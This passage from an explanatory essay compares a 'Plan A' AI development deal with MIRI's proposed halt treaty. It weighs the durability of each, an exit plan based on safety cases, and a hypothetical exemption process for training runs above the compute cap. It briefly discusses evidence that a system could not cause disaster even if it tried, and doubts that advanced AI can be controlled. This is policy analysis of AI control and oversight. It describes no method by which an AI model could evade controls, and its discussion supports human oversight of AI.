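Plan A also has to last about ten years. One of its authors puts the chance that such a deal collapses or is badly impaired within five years at 35% to 40%, with wide error bars. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 40% chance of surviving intact for ten years. He guesses that a halt would be even less stable, because governments would not have the better AI that could help them enforce the deal.

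Suppose each deal collapses after three years. Under Plan A, researchers would have had three years of help from increasingly capable systems, but the race would restart with far more chips and much closer to superintelligence. A halt would have produced less research, but the race would restart further from superintelligence, provided governments had also limited chips. Which outcome is worse depends on how much of the Plan A research turned out to be right.

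In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he thinks people working with AI systems on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he doubts that developers would listen to that conclusion. He still thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

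The parties could also end a halt gradually, by raising the cap in steps after a few years at 10^24 FLOP. From then on, their treaty would look much like Plan A with a later start.

### Whether the MIRI agreement has an exit plan

Some supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI's halt has no exit plan. On LessWrong, one critic argued that the agreement would end only once safety research had succeeded, but would greatly slow that research by denying researchers access to capable models and large experiments. The critic would let researchers work on the strongest models they could confidently control.

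A defender replied that the treaty creates a governing body that can change the rules. Once developers produce credible safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use), the body can approve them. On this view, writing the details now would be a mistake because the people in charge later will know more.

The critic answered that a body that approves development based on safety cases is running Plan A. The defender largely agreed, and saw little difference between the two plans except in what governments should aim for first.

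The text supports the defender on the legal point, because the council that Scher and colleagues propose can raise the cap whenever its members agree. But the critic is right that being able to approve safety cases doesn't produce them. The technical body could grant exemptions for safety research, but it might rarely do so if it feared being blamed for an accident.

Some people who favour a halt don't expect present methods ever to produce a convincing safety case. Larsen mentions versions of Plan S that would allow development to resume only after a different kind of breakthrough, such as reliable lie detectors for AI, computer emulations of human minds, or ways to make people more intelligent. The last could take a very long time. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that raising intelligence across the whole population would be almost impossible within 30 years. A smaller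 group of enhanced researchers might come sooner, but the author worried they might just build superintelligence faster.

Drafters could meet much of the critic's complaint without raising the cap for everyone. They could reserve some registered chips for safety research and give any team the right to submit a safety case. If a team in Norland applied in 2031 to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, inside a guarded facility, the technical body would have six months to approve the run or publish its reasons for refusing. Other teams could learn from those reasons what evidence was missing. If the body approved the run, the parties could try the first step on one model before opening it to every developer.

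The treaty would still have to define what a safety case must show. The critic would accept evidence that a system couldn't cause a disaster even if it tried. A team might be able to provide that evidence within a few years for a model only slightly stronger than existing ones. People who doubt that such systems can be controlled would want evidence that the system's goals were safe, and nobody yet knows how to provide that.
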